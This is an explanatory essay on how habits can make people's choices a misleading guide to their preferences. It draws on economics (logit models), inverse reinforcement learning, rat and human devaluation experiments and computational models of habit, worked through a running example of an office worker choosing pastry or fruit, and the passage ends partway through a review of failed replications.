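# Habit and Preference: What Choices Reveal When Behaviour Outlasts a Change of Preference

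## Reading preferences from choices

People often keep making the same choices after their preferences have changed. A commuter who has decided she would rather cycle may keep driving for months, and a shopper who has gone off a brand may keep buying it. Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, and machine learning researchers often do the same. They can therefore mistake a habit for a preference or, if they are too wary of that mistake, dismiss a preference as a habit.

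Suppose Ana's office offers staff either a pastry or a piece of fruit each morning. Ana has always taken a pastry, but she now sincerely prefers fruit. Over the next 20 mornings, she still takes the pastry 13 times and the fruit 7 times. What should someone who sees only that tally conclude about what she wants?

### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another by her own judgement. For Ana, u is the value of the pastry to her minus the value of the fruit. Since she now prefers fruit, her u is negative. Nobody else can see u, so observers have to infer it.

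One way to identify Ana's preference is to look at her choices. A revealed preference is the ranking that an observer attributes to a person from her choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference this way, without referring to mental states. Hausman (2012), a philosopher of economics who criticises the idea, describes it as the view that preferences are the ranking implicit in people's choices. On this definition, Ana prefers the pastry, and her change of mind was not a change of preference. Opponents reply that a preference is a state of mind and a choice is an action, so a person's choices may not match her preferences. The behavioural view is still useful for prediction. A caterer deciding how many pastries to order tomorrow only needs to forecast what Ana will take, but could be wrong to infer from that forecast what she would like.

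The obvious alternative is to ask Ana. A stated preference is the ranking a person reports, and Ana says she prefers fruit. Economists have historically distrusted such answers because, unlike a purchase, an answer doesn't commit any money. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, agree that nobody should take self-reports at face value but object to ignoring them, and they give cases of people whose actions contradict their words. In the United States, 70% of smokers said that they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but failed to quit. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they saved too little. A third of those employees planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. These figures show that the gap between what people say and what they do is common, but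 not what causes it. Nicotine, procrastination and habit could each produce it, and some respondents may have given the answer that sounded respectable.

Reflective preference is the ranking a person endorses after informed consideration. Richard Arneson's demanding version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is "ideally considered" preferences, which are those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. According to the same entry, there is no easy way to find out what these would be.

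So Ana's revealed preference is for the pastry and her stated preference is for the fruit. Her reflective preference may differ from either. Suppose she came to prefer the fruit because she believed it had less sugar, but the counter serves it in syrup. If she knew this, she might rank the pastry first again, and her sincere answer would have been a poor guide to her reflective preference. Assume instead that she has made no such mistake and still wants the fruit on reflection. Her stated and reflective preferences then agree, and only her behaviour differs from them.

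### From a tally to a number

The simplest formal rule for reading preferences from choices counts one option as at least as good as another if the person ever chose it when the other was available. This rule fails for Ana. She has sometimes chosen the pastry over the fruit and sometimes the reverse, so by this rule she is indifferent between them, and would be even if she had chosen one 19 times and the other once. An observer needs a model in which choice is partly random to use how often she chose each option.

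The standard one is the logit model. On any given morning the pastry has some settled value to Ana plus a random amount, and so does the fruit. The random amounts stand for things that she notices and the observer does not, such as a tray still warm from the oven or a bruised apple. She takes whichever option has the higher total that morning. If the random amounts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the type 1 extreme value distribution, here with its scale set to one), the probability that she takes the pastry works out as

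P(pastry) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)).

When u is zero, Ana takes the pastry half the time. At u = 2 she takes it on about 88 mornings in 100, and at u = −1 on about 27. Only the difference in value enters the formula, so we couldn't tell from any record of her choices between the two whether she likes both or merely tolerates both. McFadden (1976) was already surveying models of this family in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, including one from the psychologist Duncan Luce in which each option has a weight and people choose it in proportion to that weight.

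Inferring a preference means running the formula backwards. Turned round, it reads u = ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. Ana took the pastry on 13 mornings of 20, a share of 0.65, so

u = ln(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ +0.62.

A learner (any person or program that draws this inference) therefore concludes that Ana prefers the pastry. This estimate of her preference has the wrong sign, so its size hardly matters.

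Twenty mornings are not many. A fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads 13 times or more in about 13% of trials, so a careful learner would hold the conclusion loosely. But more data would make the learner more confident in a false conclusion. If Ana kept up the same rate for 200 mornings, the estimate would still be +0.62, with a 95% interval from about +0.33 to +0.91, and the learner would be almost certain that u is positive. A learner who trusts the model will reject the true value of u, −1, long before suspecting the model. If the model were right, that value would produce 13 or more pastries in 20 mornings only about once in 2,500 tries.

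### The same inference for sequences of actions

Many choices also affect later ones. If Ana takes the fruit she may be hungry by eleven, and her choice at nine may reflect that prospect as well as her taste. Inverse reinforcement learning handles cases like this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the actions and infers the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The inference therefore depends on the assumption that the observed behaviour collects as much reward as possible.

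The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some state s and takes an action a. She receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on what she did. She discounts later rewards by a factor β between 0 and 1. The worth of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what she can expect afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (expected value of the next state).

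The logit formula still holds with Q in place of the simple values, so the log odds of one action over another equal the difference between their Q values, just as the log odds of pastry over fruit equalled u. The learner must now also separate the reward Ana gets now from the consequences she anticipates.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how econometrics and machine learning came by different routes to similar methods for inferring preferences from choices. Econometricians began with McFadden's models of single choices in the 1970s, which Rust, a co-author of the survey, extended to sequences of choices in 1987. Machine-learning researchers began with Ng and Russell in 2000 and adopted a logit-style rule, which they call softmax, later that decade. By 2010 Brian Ziebart and colleagues had derived a method that Rawat and Rust call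 nearly isomorphic to the econometric one. The fields still disagree about why people's choices look random. Econometricians assume that people always choose what is best for them at that moment and that the observer doesn't know all their reasons. Much of inverse reinforcement learning instead treats the decision rule itself as random. Economists mostly want to use the results to predict the effects of new policies, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to train programs from demonstrations.

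The disagreement makes no difference in Ana's case. Both accounts give +0.62 for 13 pastries in 20 choices, because both assume that she pursues what she values, with some noise. Neither allows for the possibility that she takes the pastry simply because she always has. Rawat and Rust note that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who fall short of rational choice. The methods are already used outside the laboratory, and the largest published application they know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to infer travellers' route preferences.

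A reward function that fits the data well may not show what a person wants. Ng and Russell had already pointed out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Rawat and Rust give an extreme example, defining the reward for each action as the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This "reward" reproduces any behaviour perfectly, whatever lies behind it. For Ana it would be −0.43 for the pastry and −1.05 for the fruit, a difference of 0.62 again. These numbers only restate how likely she is to choose each one, so their perfect fit is no evidence of what she wants.

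### What else moves the choice

A confound is a factor that affects the outcome but isn't the one an observer means to measure, so the observer credits its influence to the wrong cause. Here the observer means to measure Ana's preference, and the confound is habit, a learned tendency for a familiar setting to prompt a familiar action. The logit model above contains only u, so the estimate of u includes whatever habit contributes to those 13 mornings.

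Retirement saving shows how large a confound can be, although the confound there is the default option rather than habit. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for new employees. When employees had to opt in to the savings plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after hire. When the companies enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan at that point. Under the naive formula, these shares imply a value of joining between −1.10 and −0.28 with opt-in, and between +1.82 and +3.18 with automatic enrolment. The change in enrolment rule is unlikely to have reversed employees' preferences about saving.

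A learner's assumptions about the chooser can also reverse its conclusion. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulated someone who walks through a small town to find a meal and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that assumes noisy but otherwise rational choice infers a preference for doughnuts. A learner that allows for the chooser giving in to temptation when the doughnut shop is close by puts the probability of a preference for the café at 0.59. This is only slightly better than even, though it rises if the learner starts by assigning random error a lower probability. The example concerns temptation rather than habit, but it shows that choosing doughnuts twice as often can be compatible with preferring the café when the learner has another way to explain those choices.

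### Two errors and their costs

A caterer who mistakes Ana's habit for a preference might stop ordering fruit, on the evidence that staff like her prefer pastries. Ana would lose the seven mornings on which she got what she wanted, and the caterer would lose a fruit customer who was, if anything, likely to want more of it. The forecast may also fail, because an estimate of +0.62 implies that she will take the pastry 65% of the time wherever both are offered, and if part of that figure is habit, it may not hold in a new building. Rawat and Rust describe a similar failure in self-driving cars, where a reward inferred from city traffic can work well in town but badly on rural roads if it mixes what drivers want with how city traffic behaves. Governments can misjudge welfare in the same way, since economists use inferred preferences to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. If the inferred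 preference has the wrong sign, a policy that harms people will appear to help them.

A colleague of Ana's might have the same record, 13 pastries in 20 mornings, simply because he likes pastries. An office manager who has read about habits might decide that he eats them out of habit and move them out of sight for his own good. The manager would have mistaken a preference for a habit, and the colleague would lose something he wanted because someone else claimed to know better. Beshears and colleagues are more willing than most economists to doubt that choices reveal people's interests, yet they insist that when a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, the government should respect her preference. If forced to choose between government paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would take autonomy "without hesitation". They would let governments give advice that people are free to ignore,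 but only where several different measures of what people want agree.

Mistaking a preference for a habit is also harder to correct from behaviour. Once the manager has decided that the colleague takes pastries out of habit, each further pastry looks like more of the same. Nothing the colleague does at the counter can show the manager otherwise, so he would have to say that he wants the pastries, and the manager would have to believe him.

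How much either error matters depends on what the observer does next. If a caterer keeps both items on the counter, being wrong about both Ana and her colleague does little harm. But a caterer with room for only one item will disappoint one of them, and can't use their identical tallies to decide which.

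## What a habit is and how it can outlast a preference

Ana and her colleague have the same record of 13 pastries in 20 mornings, but only hers conflicts with what she wants. Explaining her record requires a definition of habit that goes beyond "something she often does" and an account of why a habit doesn't end as soon as her preference changes.

A habit is a learned tendency to perform an action in response to a familiar cue, largely regardless of how much the person now values the outcome. A cue is a feature of the setting, such as a place, a time of day or whatever the person did just before. Ana's cue might be seeing the counter at nine o'clock or hanging up her coat.

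Social psychologists tend to stress the cue that triggers a habit. *Habits* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) describes habits as automatic responses to features of a setting in which the person has often acted the same way before. Researchers who study animal learning stress that habitual behaviour is insensitive to the value of its outcome. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) counts behaviour as habitual if it continues after an experimenter makes its outcome unattractive (devaluation) or after the outcome stops depending on the action (contingency degradation).

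Each part of the definition excludes something. A person who passes a bakery and remembers that she wants bread is responding to a cue, but she wouldn't go in if she had stopped liking bread. A person who keeps ordering a dish because she hasn't heard that the recipe changed ignores its present value only because she doesn't know it. Neither has a habit in the sense used here. The words "little regard" allow for degrees. Ana took the fruit on seven mornings, so her habit can't have determined every choice.

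### Near neighbours

Habit is most easily confused with frequency, because frequency is the easiest thing to record. In diary studies that Neal and colleagues summarise, people repeated about 45% of their everyday behaviours in the same place almost every day. Some of that repetition was surely habit, but people also repeat things because they want the same result each time, as Ana's colleague does. Drivers fasten their seat belts constantly, in the same setting and with hardly a thought, and nearly all of them want the protection. Since the value of that protection never changes, we can't tell from watching drivers whether it still influences what they do.

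A habit is a tendency to do something, whereas a skill is an ability to do it well. A pianist who can play a concerto from memory doesn't start playing whenever she sees a piano. Both come from practice, though, and they can be hard to distinguish within a single movement. Neal and colleagues mention a golfer trying to correct a well-practised but faulty swing. He deliberately decides to hit the ball, but once he has taken his stance, the old swing tends to run to the end as a unit.

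Addiction often involves an intense present desire, which a habit doesn't need. A smoker might light up with her morning coffee out of habit, without any craving, because the coffee is there, and then smoke at noon because withdrawal has made her miserable and she badly wants a cigarette. Researchers disagree about how much of addiction is habit. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) cite mounting evidence that habitual choice characterises substance use disorders, along with studies that conflict with it.

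Weakness of will also involves a want. Someone who thinks she should go to the vegetarian café but gives in at the doughnut shop is choosing what appeals to her most at that moment. A daily trip to the doughnut shop could be either weakness or habit, and a diary study by Neal and Wood suggests one way to tell them apart. They strained people's self-control on two days out of four by having them use their non-dominant hand for everyday tasks. On those days people did fewer of the things they did only occasionally but kept up their habits, including afternoon trips to Krispy Kreme and visits to the gym. Temptation could explain the doughnut trips, but it is unlikely to explain the gym visits. The study was still an unpublished manuscript when Neal and colleagues described it, so it is more an illustration than a firm result.

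A standing plan is a decision that a person makes once and follows without reconsidering it, such as always taking the stairs. She would abandon the plan if she learned that her reason for it had gone. Suppose a driver adopted a detour during roadworks and still takes it a month after they ended. If nobody has told her that the road is open, she is following a plan based on outdated information. If she knows, means to go straight on and turns off anyway, she has a habit. Many cases are less clear, and the philosophers Kalis and Ometto argue that a substantial share of habitual behaviour is both intentional and done for reasons. They may be right, since a person can respond to a cue and also have a good reason for the response. The definition here depends on what she does once she knows her reason has gone.

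### Rats and spoiled food

Experimenters can deliberately remove the reason for a behaviour, and they first did so with rats. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then taught the rats to avoid one of the foods by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate it, which made them ill. The experimental group learned to avoid the food they had earned by pressing the lever, and the control group learned to avoid the free food. Finally, the rats were given the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

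Withholding the food in this last stage, which psychologists call an extinction test, is important because the rats could otherwise have learned from each unpleasant mouthful to stop pressing. Without any food, they could rely only on what they already knew, which was that the lever used to bring this food and that the food was now bad. The rats in the control group had also been ill and acquired an aversion, so neither the illness nor having an aversion could account for a difference between the groups.

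In two experiments, Adams and Dickinson found that the rats that had come to dislike the lever's food pressed less than the controls. Further tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Rats acting purely out of habit would have kept pressing, but these rats adjusted to what the food was now worth to them, much as Ana would if she switched to fruit on the first morning after changing her mind.

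Adams found that extended training before the devaluation made pressing a habit, so the devaluation no longer affected it. Keramati and colleagues describe a long series of studies that repeated the finding. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) found the same shift in normal rats. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area, part of the frontal cortex, ignored the food's value even after limited training, which suggests that they needed this area to take it into account. Habits also form more readily when food becomes available after unpredictable intervals than when it depends on the number of presses, in which case pressing faster earns more.

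The modern idea of habit is based on these experiments, but they have limits. Nebe and colleagues point to recent animal studies with conflicting results about overtraining, and the effect has been even harder to reproduce in people, as the next section describes. The test also identifies habit by the absence of a change in behaviour. A rat might keep pressing because it is confused, or because it can't connect what it knows about the lever with what it knows about the food, and the experimenter would record a habit in either case.

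Keramati and colleagues report that animals that can choose between two actions with equally valuable outcomes remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Ana also chooses between two options every morning. If she had once liked them about equally, this finding would give us less reason to expect a habit than if she had clearly favoured the pastry for years.

### Three ways of choosing an action

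A planner works out what each action is worth at the moment of choosing. It stores what each action tends to lead to, and separately what each outcome is worth, and combines them:

value of action a = sum over outcomes o of P(o | a) × v(o).

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a produces outcome o, and v(o) is the present value of that outcome. If Ana's choice affects the rest of her morning, the planner adds the discounted value of what follows, as in the formula for Q in the previous section. Computer scientists call this model-based reinforcement learning because the planner uses a model of how the world works. When v(o) changes, the next calculation uses the new value without any practice, provided the planner has information about the change. In the rat experiments, the animals could discover that the food was bad before the final test.

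A cached-value learner stores a single number for each action in each setting, and the number summarises the rewards that have followed the action in the past. After each attempt, the learner updates it:

V(a) ← V(a) + α × (r − V(a)).

Here r is the reward received, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the learner got minus the reward it expected. In a sequence of actions, r plus the discounted value of the best next action replaces r. This is model-free reinforcement learning. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains that it takes little computation, because the learner only looks up a stored value, but is inflexible, because the learner can't revise its behaviour until it directly experiences the consequences. The stored value doesn't record which food produced it, so it can't fall merely because that food has become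 disgusting. Many researchers have therefore treated cached values and habits as the same thing.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed a model of habit that leaves reward out altogether. Each action available in a setting has a strength H between 0 and 1. Doing the action strengthens it whatever follows, and the alternatives weaken. The rule can be written as

H(a) ← H(a) + α_H × (1 − H(a)) for the action just taken,

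H(a) ← H(a) + α_H × (0 − H(a)) for every other action,

where α_H is a learning rate for habit. No reward appears in either line. Miller and colleagues showed in simulations that this was enough to reproduce the main findings, including the insensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation and the effect of different reward schedules. It also reproduced something that cached values don't readily explain, which is that people and animals in repeated-choice tasks tend to repeat their last action regardless of how it turned out.

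The older names for these ideas are the law of effect, under which reward strengthens an action, and the law of exercise, under which performing the action is enough to strengthen it. *The Law of Recency* gives the example of someone who has moved house but, after a long day, drives to his old address. The law of effect explains this by the high value the route has acquired over years of getting him home, and the law of exercise by the number of times he has driven it.

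### When an outcome falls from 1 to −0.5

Suppose an action has reliably produced an outcome worth 1, and the outcome's value then falls to −0.5, which is worse than nothing. The planner's valuation of the action drops to −0.5 as soon as it has the outcome's new value.

A cached-value learner with α = 0.1 starts at V = 1, but the outcome is now worth −0.5. If the learner keeps performing the action and receiving the outcome, the first update gives 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5 − 1) = 0.85, and the value after n trials is −0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ. This is still slightly positive after 10 trials and turns negative on the eleventh. If no outcome arrives, as in an extinction test, each reward counts as zero and the value after n trials is 0.9ⁿ, which is still 0.35 after 10 trials and never becomes negative.

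The table shows repetition strength for an agent that keeps performing the action every time, starting from an assumed 0.80 with α_H = 0.1.

| Trials since the change | Planner's value | Cached value, outcome received | Cached value, no outcome | Repetition strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 10 | −0.50 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
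| 11 | −0.50 | −0.03 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| 20 | −0.50 | −0.32 | 0.12 | 0.98 |

The empty tray causes the whole decline in the no-outcome column, so a cached-value learner whose food was still delicious would decline in exactly the same way. Adams and Dickinson therefore had to compare two groups of rats. A decline in pressing shows an effect of devaluation only if it is faster in the rats that dislike the food.

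Repetition strength doesn't respond to the fall in value. It grows while the agent repeats the action, however unpleasant the result, and weakens only when the agent does something else. An agent guided only by repetition would therefore never recover from a bad habit. To recover, it has to act differently often enough for the strength to shift, and in the theory of Miller and colleagues, goal-directed choice makes it do so.

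Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, illustrate how a habit can outlast a preference with a simulated agent that combines habitual and goal-directed control. Action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the rewards swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the agent soon learns that B is better, but the habit continues to favour A long after the swap, until the agent has been choosing B consistently. Each action strengthens the habit of repeating it, whichever part of the agent chose it. So someone who deliberately chooses a pastry every morning for good reasons is also training a habit, which can continue without those reasons.

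### Ana's habit in the logit model

We can apply this to Ana by adding a term to the logit model from the previous section:

log odds of pastry = u + κ × (H(pastry) − H(fruit)).

The habit weight κ measures how strongly choosing an option in the past raises the chance of choosing it again, apart from its value. Ana's true u is still −1, but after years of pastries, H(pastry) is close to 1 and H(fruit) is close to 0. If κ is 1.62, the log odds of her choosing a pastry are about −1 + 1.62 = +0.62. That is a probability of about 65%, which matches her record of 13 pastries in 20 mornings.

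If the habit changes slowly, with α_H = 0.01, each morning that Ana takes the fruit weakens the pastry habit a little and makes fruit more likely the next day. On average, it takes about 58 mornings before she picks each equally often. Eventually she takes the pastry on only about 9% of mornings, although her preference alone would have her take it on 27%, because she has acquired a habit of taking fruit. The naive estimate of u would then be −2.3, more than twice the true figure, so the same habit weight that at first hid her new preference would now exaggerate it.

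These figures depend on assumed values of κ and α_H, neither of which has been measured for office pastries. But they show that a habit can mislead an observer for a long time without completely overriding preference. Ana's preference affected her choices from the first morning, yet for about two months she still more often chose what she didn't want.

### Stored reward or repetition

Whether habits consist of cached values or repetition strengths affects how they can be broken. *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2019) reports the researchers' point that if habits depended mainly on value, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change them. Ana could then lose her habit by eating enough pastries that she didn't enjoy. If habits depend on repetition, she could eat disappointing pastries indefinitely without weakening hers, and would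 do better to make herself take the fruit. The article also notes that the evidence was a computer simulation, which can show that repetition could produce habits but not that it does.

Later experiments tested the idea on people. An option's value and how often it is chosen normally go together, since people mostly choose the most rewarding option, so Nebe and colleagues designed a task to separate them. Over five days, participants learned how many points different shapes were worth by repeatedly choosing between two at a time. Two of the shapes were worth 5 points each. In each session, the first appeared 30 times beside a 3-point shape and 10 times beside a 7-point shape, and these numbers were reversed for the second. Anyone trying to earn points would therefore choose the first about three times as often as the second. A cached-value learner should have been indifferent between the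 two when they finally appeared together, but more frequent choice in training went with stronger habits at test.

That result alone isn't decisive, because the shape people had chosen more often had also usually been the better of its pair. People would therefore favour it too if they remembered it as the usual winner rather than as worth 5. Nebe and colleagues' other task avoids this problem. A frame on the screen showed people which of two symbols to select, one on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and they earned nothing for either. Afterwards they chose freely, with half a second to respond. The researchers conclude that habits may arise without external reward.

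Research on mice has found a plausible mechanism. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to respond to sounds and recorded dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Neuroscientists usually interpret dopamine as a reward prediction error, the r − V(a) in the cached-value rule, but in this region it tracked an action prediction error. This is the difference between what the mouse did and what it usually did in that situation, and it corresponds to the 1 − H(a) in the repetition rule. The researchers manipulated the signal and found that it reinforced associations the mice repeated. Repetition wasn't enough for learning, because the mice needed reward prediction errors to find out which response was rewarded. The action signal then helped to stabilise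 that response.

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people who had learned which responses earned rewards. A combination of fast working memory and a slower, habit-like process fitted their choices best, and neither was a standard form of reward learning. Behaviour that seems to come from cached values may therefore come partly from working memory and partly from repetition.

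Together these studies are good evidence that repetition contributes something to habit that reward doesn't. They don't rule out a role for cached values. Also, habits that people acquire over five days in a laboratory may differ from ones they have had for years.

### Why rely on habit at all?

Habit can keep an agent doing what it no longer wants. Keramati and colleagues argue that relying on habit can still be close to optimal, because planning takes time that the agent could spend collecting rewards.

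In their model, the habit system stores a range of plausible values for each action as well as an average. Before each choice, the agent uses these ranges to estimate how much it would gain by finding out an action's exact value. The information helps only if it would change the choice, either because the apparent favourite turns out worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out better than the favourite. Keramati and colleagues call the average gain the value of perfect information, or VPI. The agent deliberates about action a only if

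VPI(a) > R × τ,

where R is the average reward the agent earns per unit of time and τ is how long deliberation takes.

Suppose the stored average is 1.0 for the pastry and 0.4 for the fruit, and that thinking about the choice takes two seconds and loses 0.005 in value per second, or 0.01 in total. When Ana is new to the office, her estimate for the pastry is rough, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The VPI for the pastry is then about 0.028, more than the 0.01 lost, so she should think. After months of experience, the standard deviation has fallen to 0.2 and the VPI to less than 0.0001. The loss from thinking is now more than a hundred times the likely gain, so she should take the pastry without thinking.

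This rule is sensible in a stable world, but it can fail when something changes, because the agent estimates the benefit of thinking from its habitual values alone. Suppose Ana reads something that puts her off pastries. Her planning system would now choose fruit, but her habitual values and the VPI are the same as they were the day before, so she doesn't stop to plan, and her habit outlasts her preference. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and give verbal instructions as an example of information that could change a person's plans without changing her estimate of whether planning is worthwhile.

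The model also accounts for the animals that stayed sensitive when two options had equal value. If the pastry and the fruit both have stored averages of 1.0, the VPI with a standard deviation of 0.2 is about 0.08, so the agent keeps deliberating even after long experience. Rats provide some direct support for the assumption that deliberation is slow. They pause at a junction in a maze and turn their heads from one path to the other, and they do this much less after extensive training. The assumption that planning yields perfect information is more doubtful. Keramati and colleagues adopt it as a simplification and defend it mainly for devaluation experiments.

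Other researchers doubt that any such arbitration takes place. In *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024) argue that a simpler model can explain conflicts between habits and goals. In their model, habit and goal values both feed into a single decision that builds up over time, so nothing has to choose between two systems. If they are right, each of Ana's choices is a blend of habit and preference, as in the equation with κ, whereas under arbitration some of her choices would reveal her preference cleanly and others wouldn't reveal it at all.

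Samuel Gershman and Lucy Lai have developed another justification for habit, called policy compression. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations, and a detailed policy takes more memory than a simple one. "Always take the pastry" requires no information about the situation, whereas "take the pastry unless it's stale, or it's Monday, or I had a big breakfast" requires a good deal. If each unit of information costs λ, the policy with the best balance of reward and simplicity has the form

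P(a | s) ∝ P(a) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ),

where P(a) is how often the agent takes action a across all situations. Taking the log odds of pastry over fruit gives

(Q(s, pastry) − Q(s, fruit)) / λ + ln(P(pastry) / P(fruit)).

So the agent's general tendency to take pastries raises the odds of taking one in every situation, including those where the fruit is better. If Ana takes the pastry on 90% of mornings overall, the extra term is ln 9, or about 2.2. On a morning when the fruit is better by 1 and λ is 1, the log odds are +1.2, so she takes the pastry with a probability of 77%. She knows the value of both, but tailoring her choice to that particular morning isn't worth the mental effort. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* connects this reasoning with evidence on repetition, noting that repeating sequences of actions is one way to balance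 reward against the complexity of a policy.

Policy compression justifies the extra term only while P(a) describes a sensible overall pattern. If Ana goes off pastries altogether, the best policy under her new preferences has a much lower P(pastry). But if she has to learn this lower value from her own behaviour, she will keep choosing pastries for a while, out of a habit that saves mental effort but no longer suits her preferences.

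### Habits as means to goals

Some psychologists think such behaviour is goal-directed. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska hold that people perform habitual actions in pursuit of goals, although they may not notice those goals. Jan De Houwer has argued that evidence for habits in humans may be overstated, since an action that no longer serves the goal an experimenter has in mind may still serve another. Ana might go to the pastry end of the counter because her friends gather there. She would then sincerely prefer fruit as food and still be doing what she most wanted at nine o'clock.

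If that is right, her behaviour should depend on the goal more than on the cue. If the friends started meeting by the coffee machine, she should quickly lose interest in pastries, however often she had taken one. If the caterer removed the pastries but the friends still met there, she should find another excuse to join them. Neal and colleagues similarly argue that people pursuing a goal readily exchange one means for another. A habitual runner, however, is unlikely to replace her run with a cycling class, which suggests to them that she isn't simply pursuing fitness. But she may have another goal, such as being outdoors, that only running satisfies.

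Experiments by Aarts and Dijksterhuis favoured the goal account. People automatically thought of a habitual action, such as cycling, only after the experimenters had brought a relevant goal to mind, such as getting to class. Neal and colleagues object that these experiments measured judgements about behaviour rather than behaviour itself. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* maintains that direct tests have shown habits to be independent of implicit goals, citing research on people, animals and computational models.

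A middle position holds that goals select habits. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that practice joins single actions into sequences, and that a goal-directed process then chooses between whole sequences and individual actions. Someone may decide to drive to work for a good reason and then take every turning automatically. If so, habitual actions should come in runs, because starting a sequence commits the person to the rest of it. Dezfouli and Balleine report evidence of such runs in a two-stage decision task. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, add that people need such sequences to cope with the scale of real life, but lose flexibility by not deliberating at each step. A change in how much a person values the destination can then affect whether she sets off, but have little effect once she is on her way.

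The strict goal account is hard to refute, because its defenders can answer almost any case of persistence by proposing one more goal. It becomes testable when they name the goal in advance, so that someone can remove it and see whether the behaviour stops. Believers in habit face a similar demand, since failing to find a goal doesn't prove that there was none. Anyone inferring preferences from choices should correct for the two explanations differently. If Ana takes pastries from habit, the learner should discount part of her record. If she takes them because doing so lets her see her friends, her record is good evidence of a preference, but the learner is wrong to think the preference is for food.

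## Laboratory tests of behaviour after an outcome loses its value

Well-practised rats often keep pressing a lever after the outcome it produces loses its value. If people behave the same way, the choices they have made most often could be the least reliable guide to what they want now. An experiment published in 2009 suggested that people do behave this way, but later attempts to repeat the result have failed.

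### One day of practice or three

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, adapted the rat experiment for 32 people in a brain scanner. When one picture was on the screen, pressing a certain button could earn M&Ms. When another was shown, a different button could earn Fritos. People could press as often as they liked. Rewards became available at unpredictable moments, every ten seconds on average, because rats form habits most readily on such a schedule. One group practised for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the other for twelve sessions over three days.

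The researchers then asked each person to eat one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant. Back in the scanner, people could press the buttons for another three minutes, but no food appeared. The one-day group pressed less for the food they were full of than for the other food. The three-day group pressed for both at about the same rate. If practice had no effect, fewer than one in 20 such experiments would show a difference this large between the groups.

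Both groups rated the food they had filled up on as much less pleasant than before, and their ratings fell by similar amounts. A stronger dislike of the food in one group therefore doesn't seem to explain the difference in pressing. But after the researchers excluded one outlier, the groups had 16 and 15 people, and samples of that size often give misleading results.

### Failed replications

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five experiments, all of which failed to show that more practice creates stronger habits. In the first two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid an electric shock or an unpleasant noise. The researchers then disconnected one of the two electrodes or removed one of the two earpieces, so that one pedal no longer served any purpose. People cut their use of that pedal by 74% in the shock experiment and 79% in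 the noise experiment, and barely changed their use of the other. In the noise experiment, a group with 48 practice trials per picture seemed less sensitive to the change than a group with 4. A third group with 96 trials was no less sensitive than the group with 4, however, so the pattern doesn't look like an effect of practice.

In the third experiment, people earned coins by responding to pictures, some of which they had seen 160 times and others only 32 times. After an imaginary stock market crash, some coins subtracted points. Each picture stayed on the screen for one second, and people had to avoid responding if it led to one of these coins. They did this equally well for both sets of pictures.

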